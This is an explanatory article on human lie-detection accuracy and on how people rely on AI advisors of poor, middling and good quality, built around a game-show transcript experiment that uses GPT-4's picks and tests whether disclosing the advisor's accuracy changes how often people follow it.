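# Unreliable AI advice in lie detection: the harm done by a poor advisor and the benefit of a good one

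## Judging lies with and without an AI advisor

Lie detection is the task of deciding whether another person is telling the truth. Psychologists have measured for decades how often people get it right without help. Computer programs now attempt the same task, many by analysing the words of a statement, and a person can consult one before deciding. For example, an insurance clerk might have to settle a claim from a driver who writes that they stopped at a red light, moved off on green, and were hit from behind by a car that ran its own red light and sped away. The driver may have exaggerated the damage to get a bigger payout. Next to the text, the clerk's screen shows a scale from "lie" to "truth" with a marker well over on the "lie" side, but it doesn't show how often the marker has been right.

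The clerk is invented, but the claim and the scale come from a real experiment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 members of the public short accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines. They explained what each writer might have gained by lying, and they put a verdict from a lie-detection program beside each account. (The program did not exist. The researchers generated its verdicts themselves so that they could set its accuracy, which, unlike the clerk, their readers knew.)

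Whether the clerk should let the marker decide depends on how well the clerk would do without it.

### How well people do alone

People are slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 research reports with 24,483 judges, who were right 53.98% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. The judges had no training, polygraph or way to check the facts. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 messages from strangers. Usually half the messages were lies, and most lasted under a minute. More than three quarters of the 292 groups that made simple true-or-false judgements beat 50%, but fewer than one in seven beat 60%. The best group was right 73% of the time and the worst 31%, and Bond and DePaulo attribute nearly half of the variation between groups to sampling error.

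The average combines judges' accuracy on true statements (61.34%) with their lower accuracy on lies (47.55%, given as 47% in the paper's abstract).

Later work supports the 54% average. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) re-examined this meta-analysis and two others in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* and found the average very stable across laboratories. They object to rounding it down to "chance", because the four-point margin above chance is small but reliable. They also reused data from an unusually large experiment in which 50 people took turns answering questions and judging one another's answers. Of the 19,348 judgements, 55% were correct.

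Accuracy was lower in the more recent *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), in which 246 people each judged eight accounts of an accident, a crime, a loss or some other bad experience, half of them made up. The judges got 59.15% of the truths and 38.41% of the lies right, an average of just under 49%. This is weak evidence of a decline, because a result five points below the long-run average is within the usual spread of the older studies. The accounts also came from only 14 speakers, so a few unusually good liars could have lowered the average. Speakers differ from one another far more than judges do, about seven times as much according to an estimate cited by Levine, Daiku and Masip.

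Bogaard and colleagues found that people who read a transcript judged lies about as well as people who heard a recording or watched a video. Bond and DePaulo had also found no significant difference between transcripts and recordings with sound; only silent video made people worse. The clerk, who has only text, is therefore at no particular disadvantage.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concludes that people's accuracy stays close to 50% mainly because liars and honest people behave much alike, and less because people look for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting or averted eyes. If that is right, teaching the clerk better signs will not help much. Bogaard and colleagues' data point the same way. Judges who knew more about which verbal signs are valid gave true statements slightly higher credibility ratings, but they were no better with lies. In *Deception and Deception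 Detection*, Timothy Levine explains that accuracy is just above 50% because a few people are terrible liars who give themselves away, while the rest lie competently. He also points out that most lies in everyday life come to light afterwards, through a confession or some piece of evidence, so the clerk's best way to catch a lie may be to phone the garage.

### Truth bias

People correctly identify fewer lies than truths because they tend to believe what they are told, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges called about 56% of messages true, although only half were true in most of the experiments. In the large experiment that Levine, Daiku and Masip reused, judges called 63% of messages true.

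The usual explanation is Levine's truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people believe what others tell them, without considering that it might be a lie, unless something makes them suspicious. He regards this as sensible because conversation could hardly work if listeners had to verify each sentence, and because most people are honest most of the time, so belief is usually correct. The drawback is that people miss the occasional lie.

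Listeners believe by default until something triggers suspicion, such as an inconsistency in the story, a motive to lie, or a warning from a third party. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a review of research on deception and autism, describes how a strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious and leads them to examine the statement. If they find enough evidence, they conclude that it is a lie. Otherwise, they go back to believing.

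Asking a judge "truth or lie?" makes the judge think about lies, so the default does not apply in its pure form to experiments. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, he and a colleague deliberately raised participants' suspicion, but the participants still leaned towards belief. Levine's theory allows for this because it holds that the bias can outlast the default.

Bond and DePaulo offer a different reason for the lean toward judging statements true. They think people hold a double standard, excusing their own lies as minor and practical but seeing other people's lies as a serious moral failing. Calling a statement a lie then means calling the person who made it a liar, and people hesitate to make that accusation on weak evidence.

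Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different reactions from the clerk. On Levine's account, a marker on the "lie" side is the kind of third-party warning that ends the default, so it should make the clerk examine the claim more closely. If Bond and DePaulo are right, the clerk will still be reluctant to accuse the driver after seeing the marker, and may decide not to.

### Two errors

The clerk can go wrong in two ways. Believing an exaggerated claim is a missed lie. Rejecting an honest one is a false accusation. When a person judges statements one at a time, these errors come apart, and it is easy to reduce one by committing more of the other. A clerk who approves every claim never accuses an honest driver and misses every lie. A clerk who rejects every claim does the reverse. If half the claims are lies, both clerks score 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin, though their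 customers would certainly notice the difference. (Real claims are not half lies, and the two errors do not cost the same.)

Across the studies in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, groups that caught more lies also tended to recognize fewer truths, with a correlation of −0.53. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were and little in how well they could tell lies from truths. Similarly, according to the 2025 paper *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, trusting people are no better or worse at detecting lies than anyone else. They say "true" more often, so more of their mistakes are missed lies.

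In some experiments, people cannot miss fewer lies by making more false accusations, or the reverse. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and only one of them is. The reader has to pick the honest one. A wrong pick means believing a liar and rejecting the person who told the truth, so a reader who gets 40 transcripts out of 100 wrong has missed exactly 40 lies and made exactly 40 false accusations. The task also cannot reveal truth bias, because the reader must disbelieve two of the three speakers.

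Guessing is right 33% of the time in this task, where the choice is among three, and 50% of the time when single statements are judged true or false, so percentages from the two tasks can't be compared directly. A score of 54% is about 21 points better than guessing in the first task and four points better in the second. Bond and DePaulo's 54% therefore doesn't show how well a person should do with the game show.

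### Good, poor and opaque advisors

The program on the clerk's screen is an advisor, meaning an AI system that gives a verdict on which statement or speaker is truthful while a person makes the final decision. The term comes from older research on how people take advice from one another, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do with the advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). In most experiments with AI, the person first answers alone, then sees the advisor's answer and may switch to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The design is useful because it gives two scores for the same person on the same material, unaided accuracy before the advice and final accuracy after it.

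Here, an advisor is opaque if its user cannot see how often it is right. Bhattacharya and colleagues call this the "blackbox" condition, though computer scientists more often use "black box" for a model whose inner workings nobody understands. The clerk's program could run on ten simple published rules and still be opaque if the clerk has no record of its right and wrong answers, whereas a neural network that its own developers don't understand stops being opaque in this sense once the screen shows "right in 70% of past cases".

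An advisor is good if it is right more often than its user would be alone and poor if it is right less often, so the same program can be good for one user and poor for another. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study of interview transcripts in which lay readers were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. If a program were right on 57% of such transcripts, always following it would raise lay readers' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and lower experts' by 2.4.

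People usually differ little in how well they detect lies. Levine, Daiku and Masip report that age, education, cognitive ability and experience are all unrelated to this skill. The statements being judged probably matter more, because some speakers are much harder to read than others. A person may therefore do better than a program on one batch of statements and worse on the next. For an average person judging single statements, a good advisor only needs to be reliably more than 54% accurate.

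Researchers define over-reliance in two ways. Under the more common definition, which Raees and Papangelis describe, people over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. This is simple to count but a little unfair. A clerk who always follows a program that is right nine times in ten over-relies on about one claim in ten, even if the clerk can't tell which claims the program gets wrong and would do far worse alone. The definition also counts some harmless switches. In the game show, a reader may pick one liar and then switch to the other because the advisor picked that one. The reader has followed wrong advice but is no worse off, since both answers were wrong.

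Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define reliance by comparing the AI's advice with what the person would have done without it. People over-rely when they follow an AI on a problem they would have solved better alone, and they under-rely when they fail to use an AI that outperforms them. Their definition suits lie detection better, because the clerk can seldom tell which verdicts are wrong and so has to decide how far to trust the program over a whole run of claims. Following a poor advisor throughout such a run is over-reliance, and ignoring a good one is under-reliance. When the advisor is opaque, the clerk has to choose based on its expected accuracy, which is the clerk's belief about how often it is right and may be badly wrong.

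How much accuracy do people lose by following a poor advisor without knowing its quality, and how does that compare with what they gain from a good one? How much of the loss disappears when they are told how often the advisor is right?

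## An experiment with poor, middling and good advisors

Bhattacharya and colleagues designed their game-show experiment to answer these questions. They gave people an advisor that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, told about half of them how often it was right, and scored everyone before and after the advice.

### The game and its transcripts

The game show was *To Tell the Truth*, broadcast on American television. In each round, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and the host began by reading a signed statement of facts about that person. Four judges, mostly actors, comedians and entertainment journalists, then questioned the contestants for a few minutes, and each judge voted for the one they believed. The real person had to answer truthfully, but the two impostors could lie.

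In one round the statement came from William D. Hackett, an army captain who had climbed to the highest point on five continents. A judge asked how high Mount Whitney is. Number Three answered 20,000 feet, Number Two 14,400 and Number One 14,496. A mountaineer is unlikely to be wrong by more than 5,000 feet, so Number Three looks like an impostor, which leaves two candidates. Number Two called the steel spikes that hold a climber's rope "tetons" instead of "pitons", which could be an impostor's slip or the transcription software's error.

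The show paid the contestants $250 for each wrong vote, split three ways, so each of them earned $333 if they fooled all four judges. The real person got the same share as the impostors, so they also wanted the judges to fail. They were not allowed to lie, but they could mislead the judges with short or incomplete answers. This makes the game an odd test of lie detection, because the honest contestant wanted to pass for a liar, unlike an honest driver who wants an insurance clerk to believe a claim.

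Hazra and Majumder (2023), two of the four researchers behind the experiment with advisors, transcribed 150 rounds from the first season (1956–59) of the show *To Tell The Truth*. They wanted to find out whether language models could pick the honest contestant. They used speech-recognition software and corrected the results by hand. They also replaced the contestants' names and shuffled their numbers, so that a model could not simply recall an answer from the internet. A typical transcript has 12 to 15 questions with their answers, in fewer than 600 words.

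When Hazra and Majumder simply asked GPT-4, the OpenAI model they relied on most, for the answer, it was right 34.7% of the time, little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. They then split the task into steps. GPT-4 first went through the conversation one exchange at a time and labelled each answer by whether it fitted the signed statement and whether it was ambiguous, overconfident or a half-truth. It then reread the conversation with these labels and made its pick. This raised its accuracy to 39.3%, or 59 rounds out of 150. The show's judges, who could see and hear the contestants, had been right 41.3% of the time. In ten of the 59 rounds that GPT-4 got right, all four judges had voted for an impostor.

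### How GPT-4's picks became three advisors

For the experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted rounds that a reader could solve from the text. They transcribed 195 rounds and dropped those in which at least three judges had explained their votes by something they saw or heard, such as a suntan or an accent. They also dropped rounds in which the judges' reasons were missing or unclear. GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 74 of the 132 remaining rounds (56%).

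The filter probably explains much of the rise from 39%, because a program that reads only text cannot work out a round that depends on seeing a suntan. The filter made less difference to the judges, who were right on about 44% of the same 132 rounds, according to Bhattacharya and colleagues' slides on the study. GPT-4's 56% was therefore measured on rounds that suit a program that reads only text, and it would do worse on the show as a whole.

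To make the advisors, the researchers sorted the transcripts into the 74 that GPT-4 got right and the 58 it got wrong, then drew at random from each group. The poor advisor's set had one transcript that GPT-4 got right and four it got wrong, so its advice was right 20% of the time. The middling advisor's set had two right and three wrong (40%), and the good advisor's had three right and two wrong (60%).

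All three advisors were thus GPT-4, and every wrong pick was a mistake the model had made. The poor advisor was GPT-4 on a bad run. If someone drew five of the 132 transcripts at random, GPT-4 would get one or none of them right about 12% of the time, so a person who consults a fairly good model on only a handful of cases can easily get advice this bad.

### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 545 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and assigned them at random to six groups of 89 to 94. Two groups received advice from each advisor, and only one of them saw the advisor's accuracy. Everyone with the same advisor read the same five transcripts, in random order.

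Participants first worked alone. They read each transcript, picked a contestant and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had good reason to try, because they did not yet know that an AI would be involved and had been promised $3 for a correct pick on one transcript, which the computer would choose at the end. They then rated how difficult each transcript was.

Participants learned only then that an AI had read the same transcripts. For each transcript, the screen showed their own pick and the AI's, and they chose which to submit. The $3 now depended on the submitted pick. The AI gave no reasons, though participants could open the transcript again. They got no feedback during the task, so someone with an opaque advisor could not learn from experience how good it was.

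Participants in the other three groups also read how many of the five transcripts the AI had got right. For the poor advisor, this was one in five, "equal to a 20% accuracy rate". These participants knew how many of the picks in front of them were correct, which real users never know, because a track record covers only past cases.

Everyone who finished earned $4.25 and could earn up to $5 more. Participants earned $3 for a correct final pick, and another $1 depended on how well their stated confidence matched their results. They could also earn 50 cents for predicting how others would rate the difficulty and 50 cents for predicting how their own score would rank. The session took 29 minutes on average.

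The results were probably affected by a rule that participants could submit only their own pick or the AI's. A person who knew that the poor advisor was usually wrong might have wanted to rule out the contestant it picked, but if they had picked the same contestant, they could not switch to another. Disclosure could therefore help people ignore the poor advisor's picks, but not use them to improve their own.

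Second, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used a different game show and had an algorithm flag contestants who were likely to betray their partner. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, the flags helped viewers more when they came before the video than after it. If the same holds for transcripts, a clerk who sees the marker before reading the claim may follow it more often than participants in this experiment followed the advice. The experiment would then understate both the harm from a poor advisor and the benefit of a good one.

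### Results when people did not know the accuracy

Before any advice, participants overall were right 35.1% of the time, about two percentage points better than guessing. The table gives the results for each group, and its last column converts the percentages into correct answers out of five per person.

| Advisor | Accuracy shown? | Unaided accuracy | Switch rate | Final accuracy | Correct answers, before and after |
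|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (20%) | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 137 → 116 of 455 |
| Poor (20%) | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | 116 → 114 of 455 |
| Middling (40%) | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | 177 → 167 of 445 |
| Middling (40%) | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | 188 → 198 of 450 |
| Good (60%) | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | 176 → 225 of 470 |
| Good (60%) | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | 163 → 208 of 450 |

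With its accuracy hidden, the poor advisor led its users to give 21 fewer correct answers out of 455, a drop of 4.6 percentage points. The good advisor led its users to give 49 more out of 470, a rise of 10.4 points. Both changes are significant at the 1% level. The middling advisor led its users to give ten fewer correct answers, a change small enough to be due to chance. This is unsurprising, because these users were right 39.8% of the time on their own and the advisor was right 40% of the time, which made it neither good nor poor by the definition used here.

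The good advisor was 23 points more accurate than its users, while the poor advisor was only 10 points less accurate. In both groups, final accuracy moved a little under half of the way from the users' own level to the advisor's, so the gain from the good advisor was more than twice the loss from the poor one. The larger gain therefore doesn't mean that people took good advice more readily than bad.

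The switch rates also suggest that people could not tell a good opaque advisor from a poor one. They switched to the poor advisor's pick in 21.5% of decisions, to the middling one's in 24.3% and to the good one's in 24.9%, and none of these differences is significant. (These rates count every decision, including those where person and advisor already agreed and no switch was possible. The follow rate, meaning the share of disagreements in which the person switches, must have been higher. It would be roughly a third if people and advisor agreed about as often as chance predicts.)

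Together, the three opaque advisors added only 18 correct answers in 1,370 decisions, which is not significant. The good advisor's gains barely exceeded the losses from the other two.

Bhattacharya and colleagues report net changes and do not list how many right answers people gave up or how many mistakes they corrected. Their test statistics contain this information, though. A t-test depends on how many answers changed in either direction as well as on the net change, and only one set of whole numbers fits all the published values:

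| Advisor | Accuracy shown? | Switches | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No | 98 | 33 | 12 | 53 |
| Poor | Yes | 62 | 16 | 14 | 32 |
| Middling | No | 108 | 48 | 38 | 22 |
| Middling | Yes | 77 | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| Good | No | 117 | 19 | 68 | 30 |
| Good | Yes | 103 | 12 | 57 | 34 |

More than half of the switches to the opaque poor advisor's answer were from one impostor to another. The harm came from 33 cases in which someone had picked the honest contestant and then abandoned that answer, compared with 12 in which the advice corrected a mistake. The good advisor also led people to abandon 19 correct answers, but it corrected 68 wrong ones.

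### Results when people knew the accuracy

People who knew that the poor advisor was right only once in five switched to its pick in 13.6% of decisions, compared with 21.5% among people who didn't know. Disclosing the middling advisor's accuracy reduced switching from 24.3% to 17.1%, while for the good advisor switching hardly changed, from 24.9% to 22.9%. This pattern fits participants' expectation that the AI would make about three correct picks out of five, since the disclosed accuracy was lower than they expected for the poor and middling advisors and about what they expected for the good one.

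The drops for the poor and middling advisors remain after the researchers account for people's confidence, how difficult they found each transcript, and the fact that each person made five decisions. The estimated drops are then 8.7 points for the poor advisor (p = 0.005) and 8.9 points for the middling one (p = 0.007), compared with 1.8 points for the good one (p = 0.56). It is less certain that the effect of disclosure differed between advisors. The drop for the good advisor is not significantly different from the drop for the poor one (p = 0.12) or the middling one. Disclosure may also have reduced switching to the good advisor by an amount too small for this experiment to detect.

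Among informed users, the significant loss from the poor advisor disappeared. They began with 116 correct answers and ended with 114. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as a small gain of 0.4 points, but that is a sign error, since accuracy fell from 25.49% to 25.05%. An appendix gives the change as −0.4 points, and the combined loss for both poor-advisor groups is 23 answers, which is 21 plus two. The error does not affect the conclusion, because a change of two answers in either direction is negligible.

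Informed users still switched to the poor advisor's answer 62 times, even though four of its five picks were wrong. Perhaps they were trying to find the one correct pick. Fourteen of their 62 switches corrected a mistake, compared with 12 of 98 among people who didn't know the advisor's accuracy. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck.

With the middling advisor, uninformed users lost ten correct answers and informed users gained ten. Neither change is significant on its own, but final accuracy was higher among informed users (44.0% against 37.5%, p = 0.049). With the good advisor, disclosure made little difference, as informed users gained 45 correct answers and uninformed users 49.

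### Did disclosure really prevent the loss?

The case for disclosing the advisor's accuracy is weaker than it first looks, because people with the poor advisor ended up about equally accurate without disclosure (25.5%) and with it (25.1%, p = 0.88). Before seeing any advice, the group that would later learn the advisor's accuracy got 116 transcripts right, while the other group got 137 right and then fell to 116.

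At that stage nobody had heard of the AI, and both groups were reading the same five transcripts, so the gap in unaided accuracy must be due to chance in how people were assigned to groups. The gap is within the normal range for chance (p = 0.12), but it affects the result. The final scores show no benefit from disclosure, whereas the change from each group's own starting point shows that disclosure reduced the loss in accuracy by about 4.2 points (p = 0.028).

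The counts of switches help separate the effect of disclosure from that of the groups' different starting points. Uninformed users gave up 24% of their initially correct answers, and informed users gave up 14%. Both groups corrected about 4% of their wrong answers. If the uninformed users had switched answers at the informed users' rates, they would have lost about six correct answers instead of 21. By this estimate, disclosure was worth roughly three points, and the different starting points account for perhaps a quarter of the apparent benefit.

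The three-point estimate has a wide margin of error. The accuracy tests treat all 455 decisions in a group as independent, although they came from only 91 people. Someone who trusts the AI on one transcript will probably trust it on the next, so five decisions from one person carry less information than five from different people. The loss without disclosure would stay significant unless the correlation between one person's results was close to 0.4. The benefit of disclosure would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level if that correlation was just 0.07.

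The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment with 181 other people. Disclosure did not help in this version. Before seeing any of the AI's five picks, participants had to estimate how many were right, and they earned $1.50 if their estimate was correct. With the poor advisor, uninformed users lost seven correct answers out of 150. Informed users lost ten, or 6.7 percentage points, even though they knew the advisor's accuracy by the time they chose. They switched in 23.3% of decisions, more often than informed users in the main experiment.

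Bhattacharya and colleagues had suspected that asking for an estimate first would influence later choices, because people like to act in line with what they have just said. A person who has just put the AI at three out of five may find it hard to treat it as one out of five a minute later. This explanation is plausible, but each of these groups had only about 30 people, so the result could also be due to chance. When the two versions are combined, uninformed users lost 4.6 points with the poor advisor and informed users lost 2.0. Disclosure still looks useful, but it no longer removes the whole loss.

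The smaller version agrees better with the main one on the other results. Without disclosure, the poor advisor lowered scores by 4.7 points and the good advisor raised them by 9.7, both very close to the original figures. However, both versions used the same transcripts, so the comparison checks whether the results depended on the particular participants, but not whether they depended on the particular transcripts.

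### Five transcripts per advisor

The more serious problem is chance in which transcripts were drawn. The experiment used 15 transcripts, five for each advisor. All 12 mistakes that the opaque poor advisor corrected came from the only transcript it got right, and all 33 right answers that people gave up came from the other four. Both numbers could have been quite different with another five transcripts. Recruiting more participants would not fix this, because they would still be judging the same few speakers.

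Each advisor also came with its own transcripts, so a comparison between advisors is partly a comparison between sets of transcripts. The poor advisor's set was the hardest for people working alone, who got 27.8% of it right, significantly worse than guessing. They got 40.8% of the middling advisor's set right and 36.9% of the good advisor's. The poor advisor's set was most likely harder because impostors who fooled GPT-4 also fooled human readers. However, Hazra and Majumder found that GPT-4 was, if anything, right more often in rounds where more of the television judges were wrong.

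The measured harm was probably smaller because the poor advisor's transcripts were hard to judge. Participants had few right answers to begin with, so bad advice could turn only a few into wrong ones. An advisor that was right 20% of the time could do more harm on transcripts that readers find easier.

The choice of 20% has the opposite effect. The poor advisor was much worse than random picking, which would be right 33% of the time. The researchers made it so by taking four of its five transcripts from those that GPT-4 got wrong. Over many cases, hardly any program would do this badly by accident, but someone might design one to do so. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that malicious groups could offer people a "lie detector" designed to spread lies.

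A more ordinary bad product would guess at random. The experiment did not include such an advisor, but its results allow a rough estimate of the harm. The average participant was right 35% of the time alone, two points more than a random advisor would be. If final accuracy again moved a little under halfway towards the advisor's, the loss would be about one point. A random advisor would therefore do little harm to people who are already close to guessing. The 4.6-point loss applies to an advisor that is less accurate than chance.

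No other team seems to have replicated the experiment or published a critique of it. Its four researchers posted the paper as a preprint in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The bibliography page *Sanchaita Hazra* still listed it only as a preprint in mid-2026. The closest follow-up is a trial registered by Hazra (2025) in *Lying in Groups*, which uses transcripts from the same show to test whether three people voting together detect lies better than one person alone. It involves no AI advice, so it will not show whether the results above hold for other transcripts.

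### An AI model from 2023

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is several generations old, but this matters less than one might expect because participants never learned which model made the picks. They saw a pick from "the AI" and, in half of the groups, a percentage. The researchers set that percentage by choosing the transcripts. If a newer model had made the same 15 picks, participants would have seen the same screens.

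The model's age matters more for how often people would meet an advisor like the poor one. A model that is right 56% of the time will get at most one of five answers right about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model that is right 80% of the time. Newer models may well do better on these transcripts, but it would be hard to measure how much better, because Hazra and Majumder put the transcripts online and later models may have seen them in training.

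Lie detection has not always improved with newer models, either. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The model's best result was 57.7%, for truths and lies about people's feelings towards their friends. That task differs from the game show, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is now old, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

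The participants' expectations are also out of date. They took part no later than 2024 and guessed that the AI would get about three in five right. People who have since watched AI solve much harder problems may expect more of it. If so, they would probably switch more often to an opaque advisor's answer, and a poor advisor would lower their accuracy by more than 4.6 points.

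## When following advice lowers accuracy, and by how much

Bhattacharya and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of when an advisor helps, harms or makes no difference. It uses three probabilities:

- p_i is the person's unaided accuracy.
- p_a is the advisor's true accuracy.
- p_e is the person's expected accuracy, meaning how often they believe the advisor is right.

A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, so people in the model simply want the best chance of being right.

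### Who follows an advisor, and with what result

People who cannot see the advisor's accuracy, p_a, have to act on the accuracy they expect, p_e. In the model, they switch to the advisor's answer if p_e is higher than their own accuracy, p_i, and keep their own answer if it is lower. Those who switch are right as often as the advisor is, whatever they expected. If the advisor gets worse while their expectations stay the same, they keep following it and make more mistakes. Disclosing p_a lets people compare it with p_i directly.

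The table applies the model to the insurance clerk, who is right 54% of the time alone.

| Case | Clerk expects | True accuracy | Result if the clerk can't see it | Result if the clerk can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 70% | 45% | Follows, 45% right | Ignores, 54% right |
| Missed benefit | 50% | 70% | Ignores, 54% right | Follows, 70% right |
| No difference | 90% | 60% | Follows, 60% right | Follows, 60% right |
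| No difference | 50% | 30% | Ignores, 54% right | Ignores, 54% right |

The clerk loses accuracy by overrating a program that is worse than they are (p_a < p_i < p_e), and misses a benefit by underrating one that is better (p_e < p_i < p_a). In the last two rows the clerk is just as mistaken about the program but loses nothing, because a mistaken expectation matters only if the person's own accuracy lies between the program's expected and actual accuracy. For example, someone who is right less than 60% of the time and expects 90% from a program that is right 60% of the time still does better by following it.

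The users of the opaque poor advisor fit the harmful case. On their own, they were right 30% of the time. They expected the advisor to be right about 54% of the time, but it was right 20% of the time. The experiment has no example of users who missed a benefit because they expected too little of an advisor, since participants did not significantly underrate any of the three advisors on average.

The model is too simple in two ways. It treats everyone as either always following the AI's advice or never following it, whereas real participants switched in only some disagreements. It also assumes that people know their own accuracy, but users of the opaque poor advisor rated their picks 65% likely to be right on average, more than twice the true figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues use these ratings as p_i when they test the model, but someone who rates their own accuracy at 65% and the AI's at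 54% should never switch, with or without disclosure.

The model works better for single decisions than for averages. Confidence varied widely between decisions, and if the ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of them were below 54%. Under the model, people would follow the AI on those transcripts and trust themselves on the rest, which gives a follow rate between 0 and 1. Consistent with this, participants were about three percentage points less likely to switch for every ten points of extra confidence.

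### A formula for the size of the effect

Suppose the clerk judges 100 claims and is right on 54, while the program is right on 40 of them. Both are right on 24. Only the clerk is right on 30, only the program is right on 16, and neither is right on the other 30. Each claim is either true or false, so when both are wrong they give the same answer. They therefore disagree only on the 46 claims (30 plus 16) that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong.

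If the clerk follows the program in half of these disagreements, whichever is right, the clerk gives up 15 right answers and corrects eight mistakes. The clerk ends up with seven fewer right answers, which is half the 14-answer gap between the clerk's 54 and the program's 40.

The number of claims on which both are right makes no difference. If it were 20 instead of 24, the clerk alone would be right on 34 claims and the program alone on 20. Following half the time would then cost 17 right answers and correct ten mistakes, which is again a net loss of seven. In general:

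**change in accuracy = follow rate × (p_a − p_i)**

The same formula works for the game show, because switching from one impostor to the other doesn't change the score. But it requires the strong assumption that when people disagree with advice, they follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong.

### What the formula gives for the experiment

Bhattacharya and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they publish the figures needed for it. Dividing the change in accuracy by the gap in accuracy between advisor and user gives the follow rate that the formula requires. For the opaque poor advisor this is −0.046 / −0.101 = 0.46, and for the opaque good advisor it is 0.104 / 0.226 = 0.46. The table shows the same calculation using numbers of correct answers.

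| Advisor | Accuracy shown? | Advisor's right answers minus users' own | Change after advice | Implied follow rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No | 91 − 137 = −46 | −21 | 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.74 |
| Poor | Yes | 91 − 116 = −25 | −2 | 0.08 | −0.35 to 0.51 |
| Middling | No | 178 − 177 = 1 | −10 | None | |
| Middling | Yes | 180 − 188 = −8 | +10 | None | |
| Good | No | 282 − 176 = 106 | +49 | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
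| Good | Yes | 270 − 163 = 107 | +45 | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.57 |

People who could not see an advisor's accuracy therefore gave the poor and the good advisor about the same weight. The ranges are so wide that the exact match is luck, and they would be wider if they accounted for each person making five decisions.

The implied follow rate of 0.46 is higher than the rough estimate of a third, which assumed that people and GPT-4 agreed only as often as expected by chance. The two figures are compatible if people and GPT-4 agreed on about half of the transcripts, which is plausible if the same impostors fooled both.

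Disclosure seems to have cut the weight people gave the poor advisor from 0.46 to 0.08 and barely changed the weight they gave the good one. However, the 0.08 comes from a net change of two answers, and its range includes 0.46. The drop in how often people switched is firmer evidence that disclosure changed their behaviour.

The formula fits the results for the middling advisor badly. Under the formula, final accuracy must lie between the user's own accuracy and the advisor's. Users' final accuracy was below both without disclosure and above both with it. Chance could explain either result, but the formula is little help in predicting what will happen when user and advisor are this close in accuracy.

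### Is the harm smaller than the benefit?

For each point of difference in accuracy between advisor and users, the poor advisor lowered users' accuracy by as much as the good one raised it. An advisor as far below its users in accuracy as the good one was above them would have lowered their accuracy by more than 10 points if they had followed it at the same rate.

Disclosing the advisor's accuracy, by contrast, seems to have helped users of the poor advisor but did not help users of the good one, which was about as accurate as people expected. If people had expected 20% accuracy, disclosure would have helped users of the good advisor instead. The difference therefore comes from people's expectations and could reverse in a group that distrusts AI.

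The harm or benefit of advice can also depend on which errors it causes or prevents. The formula counts every wrong answer equally, although a missed lie and a false accusation rarely do the same damage.

### How many poor advisors cancel out the good ones

If people chose blindly from a pool containing only the poor advisor and the good one, losses and gains would cancel when the share of poor advisors was 10.4 / (10.4 + 4.6), or 69%. Out of 100 people, 69 would then lose 4.6 points each and 31 would gain 10.4 points each. With a larger share of poor advisors, following the advice would lower accuracy on average.

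The 69% break-even share depends on the two groups' different accuracies without advice. If everyone were right 35% of the time alone, which is the average across the whole experiment, the break-even share would be 62%, and the advisors in the pool would also average 35% accuracy. If people follow all advisors equally often, opaque advisors lower accuracy on average whenever the average advisor is less accurate than its users are alone.

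A person who can't tell the advisors apart should therefore decide whether to follow them based on their average quality. The three opaque advisors in the experiment were right in 551 of 1,370 decisions, compared with 490 for the users alone. Always following them would have added 61 correct answers, but the users followed them only some of the time and gained 18. Disclosure can still help when the advisors are good on average. With equal numbers of poor and good advisors, the measured changes average to a gain of 2.9 points without disclosure and 4.8 with it.

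### When the formula fails

People are often more likely to follow correct advice than incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and recognizing fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

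This selectivity roughly doubles the gain from advice. In the datasets, the AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. At the observed switching rates, advice would correct a mistake in about 7% of cases and cause one in just under 3%, for a net gain of about 4.5 points. The same number of switches made regardless of who was right would gain only 2.3 points. If the 21% and the 13% were swapped, the AI would be eight points less accurate than its users, but people who switched at these rates would lose no accuracy.

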